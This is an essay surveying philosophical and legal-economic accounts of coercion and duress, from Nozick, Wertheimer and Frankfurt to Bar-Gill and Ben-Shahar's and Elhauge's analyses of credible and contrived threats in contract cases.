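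This account has trouble with price increases. If a merchant raises his prices, his regular customers do worse than they expected, so against the predicted baseline he seems to have threatened them, when he has only made a poorer offer. It is also unclear why the recipient's preference should matter only when the two baselines differ. The philosopher Michael Gorr proposed letting it decide every case, but people would prefer to be paid without working and to get electricity without paying for it. By that test, an employer who threatens to dismiss an idle worker is coercing him.

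### Worse off than you ought to be

In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer drew on American court decisions about contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and medical consent, and dropped the predicted baseline. His test has two parts. Someone makes a threat if he proposes to leave the other person worse off than she ought to be if she refuses, usually by violating her rights. The threat coerces her only if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. The two parts resemble the Restatement's requirements of an improper threat and no reasonable alternative.

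Whether a person has a reasonable choice depends on the demand as well as the threat. A person threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but she can't claim that she had no reasonable choice but to commit a murder.

Two cases that Garnett (2018) adapts from Wertheimer in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* support using rights to tell a threat from an offer. In both, a man pays a pharmacist $50 because he urgently needs medicine. In the first, the pharmacist is private, and $50 is a reasonable price that he can easily afford. In the second, the pharmacist works for a public service that must dispense the medicine free, and she demands the $50 as a kickback. Only in the second case can he fairly ask for his money back, because he already had a right to the medicine.

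Garnett also collects cases in which Wertheimer's test gives a result that many people reject:

- A man in extreme poverty sells a kidney for $1,000, far below the market price, to a buyer who did nothing to make him poor.
- Someone desperately in love leaves a religious community because the other partner will otherwise end the relationship.
- A habitual drunk driver stops because the government has introduced a fair penalty.

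None of these people has a right to what they would lose by refusing, so by Wertheimer's test nobody has coerced them. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* gives the similar example of a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot". The officer acts legitimately, but most people would say the gunman drops his weapon under coercion.

Garnett answers that people use "coercion" for two different things. Sometimes they mean a wrong, which can cancel a promise. At other times they mean something bad in a person's life, namely that someone else's will controls it, even though nobody has violated any right. Garnett accepts a rights-based test only for the first meaning. This works well for contract law, where the question is whether a promise binds. Nobody expects a court to cancel a contract because a fair criminal law pushed someone into it. The kidney sale is harder to dismiss,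 but the objection is to an exploitative price, which is more a matter for unconscionability than for duress.

### Taking the proposer away

In a 1973 essay, Harry Frankfurt replaced Nozick's baseline, what the proposer normally does, with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. A lecture handout, *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), explains this method as subtraction. The robber makes a threat because, without him, the traveller would have kept both his money and his life. A merchant who raises a price does not make a threat, because without the merchant the customer would have had none of the merchant's goods at any price.

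Subtraction alone gives an odd result for the drug supplier. Without him the addict would have no supply, so even a demand that the addict beat someone up in return for a dose would look like an offer. Frankfurt therefore allows that refusing to provide something can be a threat when the proposer has the other person in his power. The other person must be unable to get the thing elsewhere and must need it to avoid a serious decline in welfare, and the proposer must demand something unfair or improper in return. Demanding that the addict beat someone up meets the last condition. A traveller whose magic boots can carry him away instantly is not in the robber's power, whatever the robber says.

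Zimmerman objects to the requirement of an improper price, using an example from Daniel Lyons. A donor who has supported a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and is asking for something just, so this is not a threat under Frankfurt's conditions. Zimmerman thinks it is clearly a coercive threat. Readers who believe that donors may attach any conditions they like will find the example less damaging to Frankfurt's requirement.

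Frankfurt's next condition raises a more serious difficulty. He holds that a threat coerces only if it arouses a desire that the victim cannot resist and would rather not act on. Someone with a pathological terror of bees may do anything to avoid a sting, even while believing that the sting would be the lesser evil, and Frankfurt counts that person as coerced. A calm traveller who hands over his purse because he decides his life is worth more has made a reasonable choice and remains responsible for it. Frankfurt says the traveller acts under duress, which he distinguishes from coercion.

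Frankfurt was trying to explain when people stop being morally responsible for what they do. For that purpose, he could treat a man who avoids a path because somebody will start an avalanche there the same as a man who avoids it because an avalanche is coming anyway. His condition revives the idea that coercion must overpower the victim's will, which few other philosophers require, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. As a rule for cancelling contracts, it would protect people who panic but not those who stay calm.

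### Coercive wage offers

Zimmerman wanted an account of coercion that did not depend on rights. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson had argued that capitalism coerces workers who have no capital, because they must sell their labour. Nozick replied in 1974 that a worker who must choose between a job and starvation still chooses voluntarily, provided everyone else has acted within their rights. Zimmerman noticed that, on Nozick's view, we must decide whether capitalist property is just before we can tell whether wage bargains are coercive. That decision already settles the dispute, so calling the bargains coercive adds nothing.

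He therefore keeps the predicted baseline and grants that the slave owner makes a genuine offer. An offer can still be coercive if the proposer actively prevents the recipient from reaching another feasible starting position that the recipient would strongly prefer. The slave would much rather be free, he could be free, and the owner prevents it.

Zimmerman's main example takes place on an island with two factories, both offering terrible jobs. Factory owner A kidnaps a man from the mainland, where he could find much better work, and leaves him on the beach. A then offers him a job as an alternative to starving. Factory owner B, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, offers him the same alternative to starving, with the same work and wages. Zimmerman thinks both exploit the man but only A coerces him, because only A has limited his freedom.

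He also sets a minimum for the pressure. Let A stand for doing what the proposer demands, T for the threatened consequence, and u for how much the recipient values an outcome. A proposal coerces only if

u(A and not-T) − u(not-A and T) ≥ n

where n is a threshold. A highwayman's demand easily passes it, because death is so much worse than losing money. "Your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" fails, since most people would rather have tied shoelaces. Zimmerman is unsure about a man who demands $199 and threatens to throw ink on a $200 blazer. He offers no value for n and doubts that anyone could fix one precisely.

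An editor of the journal that published Zimmerman's paper suggested a harder test. P steals a car that Q needs for work, then offers to return it if Q does a moderately disagreeable task. This proposal is clearly coercive. Now suppose that Q had stolen the car from P, who has many, and that P finds it years later, takes it back, and makes the same offer. P has again removed Q from a position that Q strongly prefers, so Zimmerman's conditions count this proposal as coercive too. Most people would say that P can do what he likes with his own car. Zimmerman admits that he is not sure, and argues that a good theory may have to override a few intuitions. This one is hard to override, because the only important difference between the cases is who owned the car, and he had set out to explain coercion without relying on that kind of fact.

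Zimmerman's treatment of wages raises another problem for anyone who uses subtraction, which is how much to subtract. In a perfectly competitive market, removing one employer's offer changes nothing, since the worker will get the same offer from another employer. Removing the whole practice of offering market wages might leave the worker better off, if a workable socialist alternative exists. Zimmerman sees no reason to rule out the larger subtraction. Nozick had doubted that it was usable, asking how anyone could know what the world would be like without, for example, any punishment for crime.

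The requirement of active prevention is also hard to apply. Workers in Youngstown, Ohio, tried to buy a steel plant that its owner was closing. A study had found the business viable, but no lender would finance them. Zimmerman leaves open whether the owners of capital had blocked the workers' alternative or declined to help them get it. If they had only declined to help, the wages they offer may be exploitative but are not coercive.

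The disagreement about coercive offers may be partly about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that one can keep the rule that only threats coerce and say that factory owner A coerced the man by kidnapping him, then exploited him with an offer. Either way, a judge who looked only at the job offer would miss the reason not to enforce the bargain.

### Rights as a source of bargaining strength

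Wertheimer's baseline is what people ought to have, but judges tend to use what the law already gives people. Robert Hale attacked this legal baseline long before Nozick wrote. His *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) reviewed a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to protect property, enforce contracts and stop private people from compelling one another. Hale replied that when the government protects property, it helps some people compel others.

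Hale observes that property law forbids a man without money to eat any food unless its owner agrees. The man could grow his own, but all the land in a settled country has owners too. He could make something to sell, but he would need equipment that belongs to someone else. The owners will lift these prohibitions for money, but he can get money only by working for one of them. Hale concludes that the law forces him into wage labour on pain of starvation.

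Workers make employers pay more by withholding their labour. Hale calls this coercion too, and concludes that everyone's income depends on how much pressure they can exert and resist. A court that takes existing rights as the neutral starting point treats the results of earlier coercion as normal.

Hale also tried to find a definition of coercion that would exclude ordinary trade. He imagined a motorist who says, "Pay me a thousand dollars, and I will take care not to run you over." Strictly, the motorist is promising to do something helpful, which is to stop the car, and threatening only to do nothing. People call it a threat because he already has a duty to stop. But if coercion means demanding payment for not violating a legal duty, then every legal system forbids all private coercion by definition, and nobody can criticise a legal system for allowing it. If it means demanding payment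 for not violating a moral duty, then calling a demand coercive cannot show that it is wrong, because one must judge it wrong before calling it coercive.

Hale's argument applies too broadly. Zwolinski (2026), in *Are Markets Coercive?*, points out that people also have a legally enforceable right to exclude others from their bodies. If excluding people from property is coercion, then someone who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the dying patient who needs it. Zwolinski takes this as a refutation of the argument. He also rejects the opposite view, common among libertarians, that voluntary exchange is by definition never coercive.

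Hale could have accepted the point about kidneys, because he wrote that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it". But then a court cannot use his concept to decide which bargains to cancel. Buying a five-cent bag of peanuts and paying off a highwayman would both be coerced, and the court would still need a reason to treat them differently. Any such reason has to compare the victim's position with some other position, or look at what the stronger party did. Hale shows that existing law would make a poor neutral baseline, but not that people can manage without one. Two AI systems with no shared law would not have even a biased baseline to start from.

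### Looking at the stronger party

In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010), Scott Anderson thinks that philosophers since Nozick have paid too much attention to how threats feel to the victim, and he returns to an older idea that connects coercion with force. On this view, a coercer creates a large difference in power, or uses an existing one that the weaker person is not to blame for, to restrict broadly what that person can do. Killing, shackling and imprisoning are the clearest methods. Cutting someone off from food, shelter or tools can do the same, and Anderson suggests that excluding someone from banks and credit might too.

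On this account, the robber and the slave owner coerce their victims because they hold and use power over them, so there is no need to choose between baselines. A prison coerces its inmates even if it never threatens them, and a law against murder is coercive even if everyone who obeys it would have refrained from murder anyway.

Unequal strength does not by itself make a bargain coercive. A large man and a small, unarmed woman can deal as equals as long as he gives her real assurance that he will not use his size against her. If he hints that he might, the difference in strength affects all their later dealings. Anderson argues that a bluff also counts as coercion, because the bluffer relies on the credibility of people who have carried out similar threats. If too many people bluffed, nobody would believe such threats.

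Anderson's account fits commercial threats less well. Austin's threat to stop sending gears hurt Loral badly, but Austin could not imprison Loral's executives or shut down the rest of its business. Anderson acknowledges that blackmail, duress and economic pressure seem not to fit, and responds by asking how the victim became vulnerable. A blackmailer who threatens to expose someone's ancestry in a hostile society is exploiting a wider pattern of power. One who threatens to expose hidden misconduct is exploiting a weakness the victim created, which Anderson finds less important. Contract law does not make this distinction, since even a guilty car dealer can cancel a deal that a customer won by threatening to report him.

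Kiener and Patterson also look at the stronger party, but they ask about authority. They start from Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German natural law theorist, who thought that certain wrongful conduct makes a person unfit to acquire a right. They draw an analogy to a police officer who tortures a suspect into confessing. An officer who got a confession that way has no right to use it, and this is a better objection than one about the state of the suspect's will.

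Kiener and Patterson's argument relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's account of what it is to make a claim on someone. A person who enforces a contract is telling a particular person, "You owe this to me, and you must answer to me for it." Kiener and Patterson argue that nobody can coherently say this to someone without having treated her as entitled to decide for herself. A person who extracts a promise from someone by improper pressure has denied her that status, and so has lost the standing to hold her to the promise.

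This neatly explains why duress makes a contract voidable and not void. The victim did consent, but the other party lacks the authority to rely on her consent. She can restore that authority by affirming the contract, somewhat as a person restores a relationship by forgiving a wrong. But Kiener and Patterson also expect her to protect herself. If she could have gone to court in time and didn't, she loses the right to complain. They expect more of a large company than of a consumer, and less still of someone whose trustee is pressing her to sign, since the point of having a trustee is not to need protection from him.

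So Uncool has no standing to rely on the owner's consent in Slander, but does in Boycott. Austin could have asked any price before it signed its first contract with Loral, but it lost the authority to demand more once Loral depended on its deliveries. Both verdicts seem right. But the theory mainly explains why a threatener who uses improper pressure loses his rights. To determine which pressure is improper, Kiener and Patterson turn to the norms of each kind of relationship, so the parties need to have a relationship that has norms.

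Kiener and Patterson give the example of a manufacturer that urgently needs a machine part to fulfil a government contract, and whose regular supplier demands five times the usual price. Paying would cripple the manufacturer, and so would missing the deadline. Since the two are about equally bad, refusing would be reasonable, so a court that insists on "no reasonable alternative" might reject a duress claim. Kiener and Patterson think this is a mistake. They use Feinberg's distinction between pressure and burden to argue that the pressure may be moderate but the burden is severe, and they call the supplier's conduct plainly coercive.

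Kiener and Patterson's criticism of the "no reasonable alternative" rule is persuasive, since a threatener should not benefit from making a demand nearly as ruinous as the threat. Their verdict on the supplier is harder to accept. The supplier did not break the machine, set the deadline or promise the part at the old price. They themselves insist that a person's desperate situation is not duress, and a supplier that finds a customer in trouble and charges what it can is hard to distinguish from factory owner B.

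### When nobody caused the emergency

Wertheimer gave the best-known reason for enforcing bargains that people make in desperate circumstances. Nobody wants to have cancer, he wrote, but people who have it want to be able to authorise chemotherapy or surgery. Likewise, people who are unemployed and close to starvation want to be able to accept an unattractive job. If desperation made consent invalid, surgeons could not operate on the dying without legal risk, and employers and buyers would avoid the people who most needed to deal with them.

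The Leffmanns' sale of their Picasso is an uncomfortable example. A rule that let refugees cancel such sales years later might have left the couple unable to find a buyer. Kiener and Patterson cite the trial court's decision as consistent with Wertheimer's view.

Wertheimer's argument is a reason to protect a drowning man's power to bargain for rescue, but not to let the rescuer keep whatever he can get. In one of Zimmerman's examples, a passer-by finds a man drowning and agrees to an easy rescue only in return for the man's life savings. Zimmerman thinks the promise is probably void, morally speaking, because the terms are so exploitative, although the passer-by has not coerced anyone.

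It also stops applying when the other party created the emergency. In *Totem Marine v. Alyeska* (1978), a company withheld money it owed a contractor, knew that this had put the contractor in desperate financial trouble, and used the trouble to obtain an agreement. The Supreme Court of Alaska held that this could be economic duress. Kiener and Patterson add that the contractor had no time to get help from a court.

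Someone who signs under threat is in much the same position at that moment as a cancer patient consenting to chemotherapy. Both want the power to make a binding deal because the deal is their way out. A traveller with a gun to his head, for example, might be very glad to make an enforceable promise to pay next week. The value of that power in an emergency therefore cannot alone explain why the law should honour the patient's consent and not the traveller's. The difference lies in how the emergency came about. Cancer doesn't become more common because patients can consent to chemotherapy, but people who can profit from an emergency have a reason to cause one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly contrasts coercers, who respond to how others judge their victims, with the weather, which doesn't.

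It is still hard to decide what counts as creating someone's circumstances. In another of Zimmerman's cases, a man quietly buys up the world's penicillin and offers it to an infected patient at an outrageous price. Zimmerman is inclined to call this coercion. If an accident had destroyed everyone else's stock and the man had charged the same price, Zimmerman would call it only exploitation. But buying penicillin is usually legal, and so was cutting Times Travel's ticket allocation. Zimmerman would ask whether the airline had actively kept the agency from a better position that was feasible, whereas Lord Hodge asked whether the airline had behaved reprehensibly.

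## Whether refusing to enforce a coerced bargain helps the weaker party

A court that cancels a promise made at gunpoint clearly helps the traveller who made it, once he is safe. It may not help the next traveller, whose robber will know that such promises are worthless.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes considered a prisoner of war who promises his captor a ransom in return for his life. Hobbes thought the prisoner had to pay because he had received what he bargained for. A weak prince who accepts a bad peace from a stronger one, he wrote, must likewise keep it unless a new and just cause for fear arises. Even a citizen who promises money to a thief owes it until the law of his country releases him, and where no ruler stands above both parties, there is no law to do so.

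John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a coerced bargain gives the stronger party no rights. If a robber breaks into a house and makes the owner sign away his estate with a dagger at his throat, the robber gains no right to the estate. Locke thought an unjust conqueror was in the same position, however large his army. He treated payments the same way as promises, so a man who hands his purse to a thief with a pistol gives the thief no right to the money. Locke knew that a conquered people may have no judge to complain to. He said they could "appeal to heaven", by which he meant that they could take up arms again when they had the chance.

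Locke argued that a robber gains no right to what he extorts, and this is hard to dispute. But Hobbes's rule that a promise to pay ransom is binding gives a captor a reason to keep his prisoner alive and let him go home to find the money.

### Ransom and parole

The economist David Friedman, in *Should Contracts Made Under Duress be Enforceable?*, describes a mugger who demands a hundred dollars from a man who isn't carrying that much. The man offers a cheque. Both know the man can stop the payment when he gets home, so the mugger may refuse the cheque and kill him. If the law made the cheque binding, the man would live and the mugger would get his money, and both would prefer that outcome.

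Friedman objects that enforcing cheques written to muggers would make mugging more profitable and so more common. A rule that enforces coerced promises can reduce the harm from each threat while increasing the number of threats. If it halves the average harm, for example, potential victims are better off as a group only if the number of threats less than doubles. Friedman thinks that muggings would become much more common and only slightly less harmful on average, so courts should not enforce the cheque.

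The philosopher Eric Chwang considers a "mail-in mugger", who extracts a promise to send the money later, and argues that coercing a promise is a much less reliable way to get something than coercing the act itself. Refusing to enforce coerced promises therefore prevents some robberies, but it remains just as profitable for a robber to take whatever his victim is carrying.

A few hundred years ago, captors routinely let prisoners of war walk about unguarded if they gave their word not to escape, a practice called parole. Some prisoners could even go home after promising not to fight until their side had released a prisoner of equal rank in exchange. An officer who broke his parole could expect his own side to stop treating him as a gentleman. Parole slightly reduced the burden of war and so may have caused slightly more of it, but Friedman doubts that the effect was large, and he thinks the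 world was probably worse off when the system broke down during the Napoleonic Wars. He says much the same of peace treaties. A treaty that ends a bombing campaign is clearly made under duress, but if nobody kept such treaties, a war could hardly end until one side had destroyed the other.

Ransom falls somewhere between mugging and parole, because money is often the only reason for taking a captive. The Mishnah, an early collection of rabbinic law, forbids a community to ransom its members for more than their value. The Talmud, which comments on the Mishnah, offers two reasons, that ransoms drain the community's funds and that they may encourage more kidnapping. Dewan (2026) builds an economic model of this rule in *The Ransom Cap* and finds that capping ransoms is better than either forbidding them or paying whatever the captors ask. Under a cap, captors can still profit from returning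 a prisoner alive, but they have less to gain from taking another.

### When the threat is credible

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2003), in *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats*, apply the argument for enforcement to ordinary commerce. They argue that when a seller credibly threatens to break a contract unless the buyer pays more, a court should enforce the higher price, even if the pressure was blatant.

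Suppose a seller has agreed to build a machine for $100,000. The buyer values it at $200,000, and the seller expects to spend $80,000 on it. Then his costs rise to $150,000. If he breaks the contract, the buyer can sue, but lawsuits are slow and expensive and the seller has few assets. He expects a lawsuit to cost him $30,000 in total, and the buyer expects to recover only $20,000 after her own costs, though full compensation would be $100,000.

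The seller loses $50,000 if he builds the machine at the agreed price and $30,000 if he doesn't, so his threat is credible. He will build it for any price above $120,000, since he then loses less than $30,000. The buyer will agree to any price below $180,000, since she then gains more than the $20,000 she would get from a lawsuit. Suppose they settle on $140,000. The possible results, in thousands of dollars, are:

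| | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| The seller delivers for 100 | 100 | −50 |
| The seller delivers for 140 | 60 | −10 |
| The seller breaks the contract | 20 | −30 |

Now suppose that courts always let buyers reclaim such price increases, on the ground that they had no reasonable alternative. The seller can predict that he will end up with $100,000 for a machine that would cost him $150,000 to build, so he will break the contract at once instead of negotiating. The buyer then gets $20,000 instead of $60,000, so a rule meant to protect her has cost her $40,000. She would much rather have the machine at the original price, but no court will give her that, because the seller will not build it on those terms.

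Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar conclude that courts should stop asking whether the victim had a reasonable alternative. A buyer with a good alternative would have refused to pay more, so nearly every buyer who agrees will have lacked one. A buyer also most needs a binding agreement when she has nowhere else to go. One objection is that she will invest less in a project if she knows her supplier can demand more money halfway through. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar answer that when the supplier's threat is credible, the alternative to paying more is a broken contract, which may harm her project more.

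Their example of a court getting this wrong is *Kelsey-Hayes v. Galtaco* (1990). Galtaco had a three-year contract to supply castings to Kelsey-Hayes, which made brake assemblies for car companies. Two years in, Galtaco was losing money and its board had decided to close the business. It told Kelsey-Hayes it would shut down unless it received 30% more, and a month later it demanded another 30%. Kelsey-Hayes agreed both times because running out of castings might have stopped a Ford production line, but it later refused to pay the increases. The court sided with Kelsey-Hayes. It considered how badly Kelsey-Hayes had needed the parts but not whether Galtaco would really have closed. Galtaco almost certainly would have, and it did close once the contract ended. If Galtaco had foreseen the ruling, it would have had no reason to stay open, and Kelsey-Hayes would have had no castings.

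### When the threat is a bluff

The result changes if the seller is bluffing. Suppose his costs have risen only to $110,000. He would lose $10,000 by building the machine and $30,000 by breaking the contract, so he will build it whatever the buyer says. If she knows this, she will refuse his demand and won't need a court's help.

The buyer usually doesn't know the seller's costs. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that they are $150,000, and she can make him a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $120,000. If courts enforce every increase, her best choice is to make the offer. A bluffing seller will accept it too, so she gains $80,000 in either case. If courts enforce no increases, the high-cost seller breaks the contract and the low-cost seller delivers, so she gains $20,000 or $100,000, an average of $60,000. If courts enforce an increase only when costs really did rise that much, she can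 agree to any demand and later reclaim the money from a seller who was bluffing. Sellers then gain nothing by bluffing, and she gains $80,000 or $100,000, an average of $90,000.

In this example, relief from duress helps the buyer only if a court can tell bluffs from real threats. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar show that some judicial mistakes only change the price. If judges overlook one genuine cost increase in five, honest sellers will ask for a rise of $25,000 instead of $20,000 to cover that risk. Judges who sometimes believe a bluffer do more damage, because they give low-cost sellers a reason to bluff. To decide whether a threat was real, a court could consider whether the seller was close to bankruptcy, how long a lawsuit would have taken, and whether the law would have fully compensated the buyer.

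A seller who can credibly threaten to break a contract cannot credibly demand any price he likes. In the example above, the seller would walk away if paid only $100,000, but his threat to do so unless he gets $150,000 is not credible, since he would accept $120,000. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar would let courts cap the increase if the courts could work out the lowest price that would keep the seller at work. The buyer might even cap it herself by announcing that she will pay exactly what he needs to continue, because he could not then credibly threaten to leave unless she paid more.

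A later article, *Credible Coercion* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar 2004), extends the argument to unconscionability, bankruptcy and plea bargains. It argues that cancelling an agreement can help the person who gave in if the threat was not credible or if the law can deter people from making such threats. The possibility of deterrence greatly limits the article's conclusion. A seller whose costs have nearly doubled did not choose his situation, and no duress rule will change it, whereas the mugger with the cheque chose to threaten his victim and could have been deterred.

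### Threats that exist only to be made

In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (2016), the law professor Einer Elhauge calls a threat contrived if the speaker would not have done the threatened act had it been impossible to make the threat. If the speaker would have done it anyway, the statement is an uncontrived warning. Elhauge thinks courts should cancel agreements obtained through contrived threats, provided that carrying out the threat would have left the victim significantly worse off, and should normally enforce agreements that follow uncontrived warnings.

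He supports this with a short proof about contracts that one side wants to change. Let C be the value of the original contract, M the value of the modified contract, and T the value of the situation if the threat is carried out. The letter t marks the value to the threatener, and r marks the value to the recipient.

The recipient must prefer the old terms to the new ones, and the new ones to the threatened act (C_r > M_r > T_r). If she had preferred the new terms to the old, the threatener could have got them just by asking. If she had preferred the threatened act to the new terms, she would have refused. The threatener must like the new terms (M_t) best, or he would not be demanding them. The only open question is whether he prefers the old terms (C_t) to carrying out his threat (T_t).

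If M_t > T_t > C_t, the party making the threat would rather carry it out than keep to the contract. The seller whose costs rose to $150,000 is in this position, because he loses $10,000 under the new price (M_t), $30,000 by breaking the contract (T_t) and $50,000 by keeping it (C_t). If the law stops him from negotiating, he breaks the contract, and both sides are worse off than under the new price.

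A seller who threatens not to build a machine unless the buyer pays more is bluffing if breaking the contract would leave him worse off than keeping to it. For example, he might gain $30,000 if the price rises to $140,000, but lose $10,000 under the original contract and $30,000 by breaking it. If the law removes his reason to make the threat by refusing to enforce the higher price, he builds the machine at the original price.

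Elhauge also argues that a law deterring contrived threats makes both parties better off when they first sign a contract. If the terms the threatener demands would reduce the total value of the deal, a buyer who expects such threats will pay less at the start and invest less in a project that depends on the seller. If those terms would increase the total value, the threatener doesn't need a threat, because he can offer a bonus larger than the recipient's loss, C_r − M_r, and smaller than his own gain, M_t − C_t. When a contrived threat fails, the threatener either carries it out, which hurts both parties, or has started a pointless quarrel.

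In the American case *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), fishermen agreed in San Francisco to work a season in Alaska for $50 each plus two cents a salmon. On arrival, they stopped work and demanded $100. The company had put $150,000 into a cannery there and could not replace them before the short season ended, so it agreed. The fishermen said that their nets were defective, but the court found that they had no valid reason to stop and refused to enforce the increase. Elhauge reasons that they would have stayed at work without the raise, since leaving meant giving up their wages and paying their own way home. If another company in Alaska had offered them $90, their warning that they would leave would have been genuine, and Alaska Packers would have been better off with an enforceable deal at $100 than with no crew.

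Even a seller with a genuine reason to stop delivering can make a contrived threat by asking for too much. Elhauge takes an example from the Restatement in which the price of metal rises and a supplier of castings demands 75 cents for each instead of the agreed 50. Rivals facing the same rise in metal prices sell the same castings for 55 cents but cannot deliver for several months. The supplier might really refuse to deliver at 50 cents, but its refusal to deliver at anything below 75 cents is contrived, since a much smaller increase would have been enough.

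### Why a contrived threat may still be carried out

A contrived threat need not be a bluff, because the person who makes it may then have new reasons to carry it out.

Most suppliers who withhold goods do it a day at a time, a tactic Elhauge compares to a loan shark cutting off one finger at a time. The supplier loses little with each extra day, since any damages are far off, but the buyer may lose a great deal. Each day the buyer has a reason to give in, and the supplier, knowing this, has a reason to hold out for one more. The supplier would lose by withholding the goods permanently, but its threat to withhold them for another day is credible.

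Someone who makes threats often may carry out an unprofitable one to protect his reputation, or because backing down would be humiliating. He may prepare, for example, by running up debts so that a court could collect little from him if he broke the contract. A threat can also work when it is unlikely to be carried out, if the result would be terrible. A person with a gun to her head will sign almost anything if there is even a 1% chance that the gunman is deranged enough to shoot.

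Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar accept that threats to withhold goods in stages can be credible, and they would enforce the resulting agreements. Elhauge thinks this encourages suppliers to make such threats when they would otherwise have delivered on time. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar make an exception for threateners who deliberately make their threats credible, such as a seller who inflates his own costs, and would let courts refuse enforcement if the courts could detect the manipulation. Elhauge doesn't need this exception, because a seller who couldn't make the threat would have no reason to inflate his costs.

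Elhauge also finds a circularity in the credibility test. Suppose a supplier would carry out a costly threat only to build a reputation that will win him better terms later. That reputation is valuable only if courts enforce the later terms, so the threat is credible if they enforce them and not credible if they refuse. The test approves either choice, so a court cannot use it to choose a rule. This is his strongest objection, because the court needs to know how threateners would behave under each rule, and credibility only describes how they behave under a particular one.

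Elhauge's test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened without the threat. In *Wolf v. Marlton Corp.* (1959), a couple who had agreed to buy a house in a new development decided to divorce. They threatened to complete the purchase and then resell to an undesirable buyer, which would lower the value of the builder's other plots, unless the builder cancelled the contract and returned their deposit. They had every right to resell, but the court held that the threat would be wrongful if their only purpose was to hurt the builder. Elhauge agrees, because sellers who can't use such a threat simply take the best price. But if the couple were angry enough to carry out the threat anyway, it would be an uncontrived warning, and the builder would benefit from an enforceable deal. Elhauge accepts that courts should still ignore anger and demand an objective reason, because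 anger is easy to fake and people can work themselves up to make their threats more convincing. He admits that this will sometimes prevent a deal that would have helped both sides.

### Lawful acts, and Nozick's mixed baseline

Elhauge applies his test only to threats of acts that are otherwise lawful. Murder and arson are already illegal, so the law can condemn a threat to commit them without asking whether the threat was contrived. Breaking a contract counts as lawful for this purpose, even though the person who breaks it may owe damages.

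His test covers governments as well as private parties. In 2010 the US Congress threatened to end states' existing funding for Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, unless they expanded it. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional coercion, but it let Congress withhold the new money from states that refused. Elhauge's explanation is that Congress would never have abolished Medicaid if it could not have made the threat, whereas it had no reason to offer the new money except to get the expansion.

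Without the restriction to lawful acts, Elhauge's proof would apply to some ugly cases. For example, a kidnapper who would have killed his captive anyway might think of offering to release him for money. His threat would be an uncontrived warning, and the captive would be better off if he could make a binding promise to pay. Locke would reply that the kidnapper has no right to the money, and Elhauge would leave the matter to the criminal law. Two of Hobbes's princes have no common criminal law, so they would first have to agree on which acts Elhauge's test covers.

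Elhauge's baseline is purely a prediction, and he rejects Nozick's mixture of predicted and moral baselines for two main reasons. First, Nozick never explains what morality requires of the threatener, so people who think breaking a contract is always wrong could use his account to cancel every increase that followed a threat to do so. Second, the moral baseline makes a difference only when the threatener was going to do the wrong thing anyway, and in that case cancelling the deal removes the arrangement that would have stopped him. If the law is too lenient about some kind of wrongdoing, Elhauge thinks it should punish that wrongdoing more heavily.

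Nozick's example of a slave whose owner beats him daily raises a problem for this reasoning. If the law permits the beatings, the owner's proposal to skip one is an uncontrived warning, and Elhauge's reasoning favours enforcing the bargain because the slave does better with it than without it. The slave may well do better, but the court would be helping the owner to collect. Under Kiener and Patterson's account, the owner has no standing to collect, whatever he would have done otherwise. Elhauge could answer that the real wrong is the law that permits the beatings, but that does not tell a court what to do while the law remains in force.

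### Taking wealth or making it

Seidenfeld and Mungan argue in *Duress as Rent-Seeking* (*Minnesota Law Review*, 2015) that a threat is wrongful if its purpose is rent-seeking, which means spending effort to capture wealth from other people instead of producing more of it. They object in particular to spending money to make a threat believable. In a companion article, *Investments to Make Threats Credible, Rent-Seeking, and Duress* (2015), they argue that victims should be able to cancel commitments won by investments whose only purpose was to transfer wealth.

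The law professor Shawn Bayern criticises their test in *The Limitations of Economic Reasoning in Analyzing Duress* (2015), using the example of a homeowner whose neighbour doesn't want trees in the yard next door. If the homeowner likes trees, he can take the neighbour's money in return for not planting any. If he doesn't care about trees and mentions planting them only to get paid, the neighbour can cancel the deal. But any homeowner can claim to like trees, and a court would find it almost impossible to prove otherwise. He might also gain something from planting them because he enjoys annoying his neighbour. Bayern adds that, under the test, a person with a valid legal claim too small to be worth pursuing could not threaten to sue, and unions could not threaten to strike. He also notes that the neighbour is under little pressure and can calmly decide whether the view is worth the price.

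Seidenfeld and Mungan have to make an exception for ordinary haggling. A bookseller who turns down $5 for a book he values at less is technically rent-seeking, because he is trying to get more of the gain for himself. They allow this because haggling is the most efficient way to find out whether a deal is worth making. Under their exception, a party can threaten to walk away and leave things as they were. Bayern calls this distinction arbitrary because it makes the status quo decisive in an argument that is supposed to be about wealth.

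### Who caused the emergency

In *Contractual Holdup and Legal Intervention* (2007), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, considers holdup, in which one party agrees to very bad terms because of an urgent need. He thinks courts should refuse to enforce the agreement, whatever the price, if the other party engineered the need. If the need arose in some other way, he thinks they should refuse only when the price is excessive.

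In one of his examples of an engineered need, a builder deliberately uses an expensive method that no other builder understands. Halfway through the job, he threatens to leave unless he is paid more. If courts never enforce the increase, he has no reason to choose that method. Refusing to enforce it also doesn't prevent any useful contracts, because the emergency would not have happened without the prospect of payment.

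In *Baker v. Morton* (1870), the Omaha Claim Club, a group in the territory of Nebraska, wanted Baker's land. The club was known for tying a rope round the necks of landowners who refused to sell and dunking them in the Missouri River until they agreed. Baker signed his land over for nothing, and the courts later cancelled the transfer. The case is a problem for anyone who looks only at whether a threat was credible. The club's threats were credible, since the sheriff and the mayor held high positions in it. But the club existed to profit from such transfers, and it would have had less reason to threaten anyone if courts had reliably cancelled them.

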